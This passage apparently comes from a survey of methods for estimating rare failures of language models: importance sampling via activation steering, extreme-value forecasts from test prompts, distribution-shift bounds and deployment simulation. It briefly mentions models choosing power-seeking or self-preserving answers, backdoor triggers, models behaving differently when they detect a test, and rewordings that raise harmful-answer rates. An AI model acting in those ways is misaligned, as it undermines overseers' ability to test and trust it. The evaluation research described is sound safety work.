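In these experiments the inputs were random and the model's response to each was fixed. A deployed model usually samples its answers, so it can also fail rarely on a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates that probability by sampling from an unsafe version of the model. The researchers make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activity. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps the answers close to ones it would write. Importance weights then correct for the difference between the two versions. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

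The researchers checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt, so the check is weak evidence of their accuracy for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. The estimate will also miss any kind of failure that the original model has but the unsafe version never shows.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use no second model to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read. Their method cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that favours difficult text. They repeat this with several strengths of preference for difficult text and combine the results. The distributions they sample from have the same form as RePULSe's target, but they use the samples to measure a rare behaviour rather than to train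 against it.

### From a small test to deployment scale

A developer with 1,000 test prompts may want to know about the worst of a million. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the prompts with the highest failure probabilities. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

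$$\ln\frac{1}{n}\approx a\,\psi_n+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000. The line through these two points gives:

| Number of prompts | Forecast failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
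| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

A test with one answer per prompt would almost certainly have found no failures, even though some deployment prompts are forecast to fail regularly. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the worst test prompt had a failure probability of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for a million prompts would drop from 6.5% to 1.2%.

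To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability that Claude models would reply with one fixed sentence, because this is quick to calculate. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

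Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given failure probability were better, off by a factor of about six or seven on average. In a separate test, the method forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 when no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one.

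A fixed sentence doesn't represent everything harmful a model could write. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for a key term, and the forecasts were still reasonably accurate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to get the probabilities with less computation. The paper used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70%, and the forecasts matched well. This was an easy test, because the second group was only about twice the size of the first and probably contained other wordings of the same requests.

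*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. Its experiments use a grid world in which an agent can act badly and a game in which a language model must not reveal a password. Making failures more predictable doesn't necessarily make them rarer, but it would help a developer decide whether to release the model.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, though they expect the trend to continue to much larger deployments. Going from 1,000 prompts to the 2.6 billion messages that ChatGPT's consumer users sent each day in mid-2025 means extrapolating by more than six orders of magnitude, and no one has checked beyond three. If a different kind of failure dominates among very rare prompts, such as one behind a backdoor trigger, it can't be predicted from the ten worst test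 prompts.

### When the inputs change

All these methods rely on the distribution of inputs staying the same, but it can change quickly. Suppose an agent fails only when a tool returns half a file, the retry times out and the backup is out of date. If each happens independently in one session in 1,000, all three happen together once in a billion sessions, so a test of three million sessions has a 0.3% chance of including the failure. If a server fault then causes all three at once in 1% of sessions, the same model at 100 million sessions a day goes from failing once every ten days to failing a million times a day.

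If no state is more than $C$ times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most $C$ times the rate in the test. This $C$ is a mismatch coefficient like the one in the policy gradient proofs. With $C=10$, three million tests without a failure still bound the deployment failure rate at one in 100,000. In the server example $C$ is ten million, so the bound is useless. Testing from the known state gives a more useful bound. If 3,000 sessions started under all three conditions produce no failure, the failure rate under those conditions is below 0.1%, however common they become. During the fault, failures would then affect at most 0.001% of all sessions.

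Rewording a prompt can make a rare failure much more common, even when the rewording isn't meant to. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was five in a trillion. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, it was 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. With Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request went from zero to 14%. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings did produce harmful answers, but a probability of five in a trillion is too small to check that way. Picking the worst of 25 also exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. However, attackers also look for the wording that works best, and once one of them posts it, thousands of people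 can use it.

Using real conversations makes the test distribution more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) take past conversations with identifying details removed, keep the beginning of each and have a new model write the next reply. They argue that most safety tests cover too little, don't resemble normal use and are easy to recognise as tests. The last problem matters because a clean result is weak evidence about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. In a study of GPT-5.4, they report that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of bad behaviour whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release.

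Replaying the beginnings of old conversations is useful for measuring behaviours common enough to count, but ruling out a one-in-a-million failure would take about three million replayed conversations. The replayed beginnings also contain an older model's replies, so they can miss states that the new model would reach through its own replies over several turns. And if the new model comes with a new tool, none of the old conversations will contain that tool's errors.
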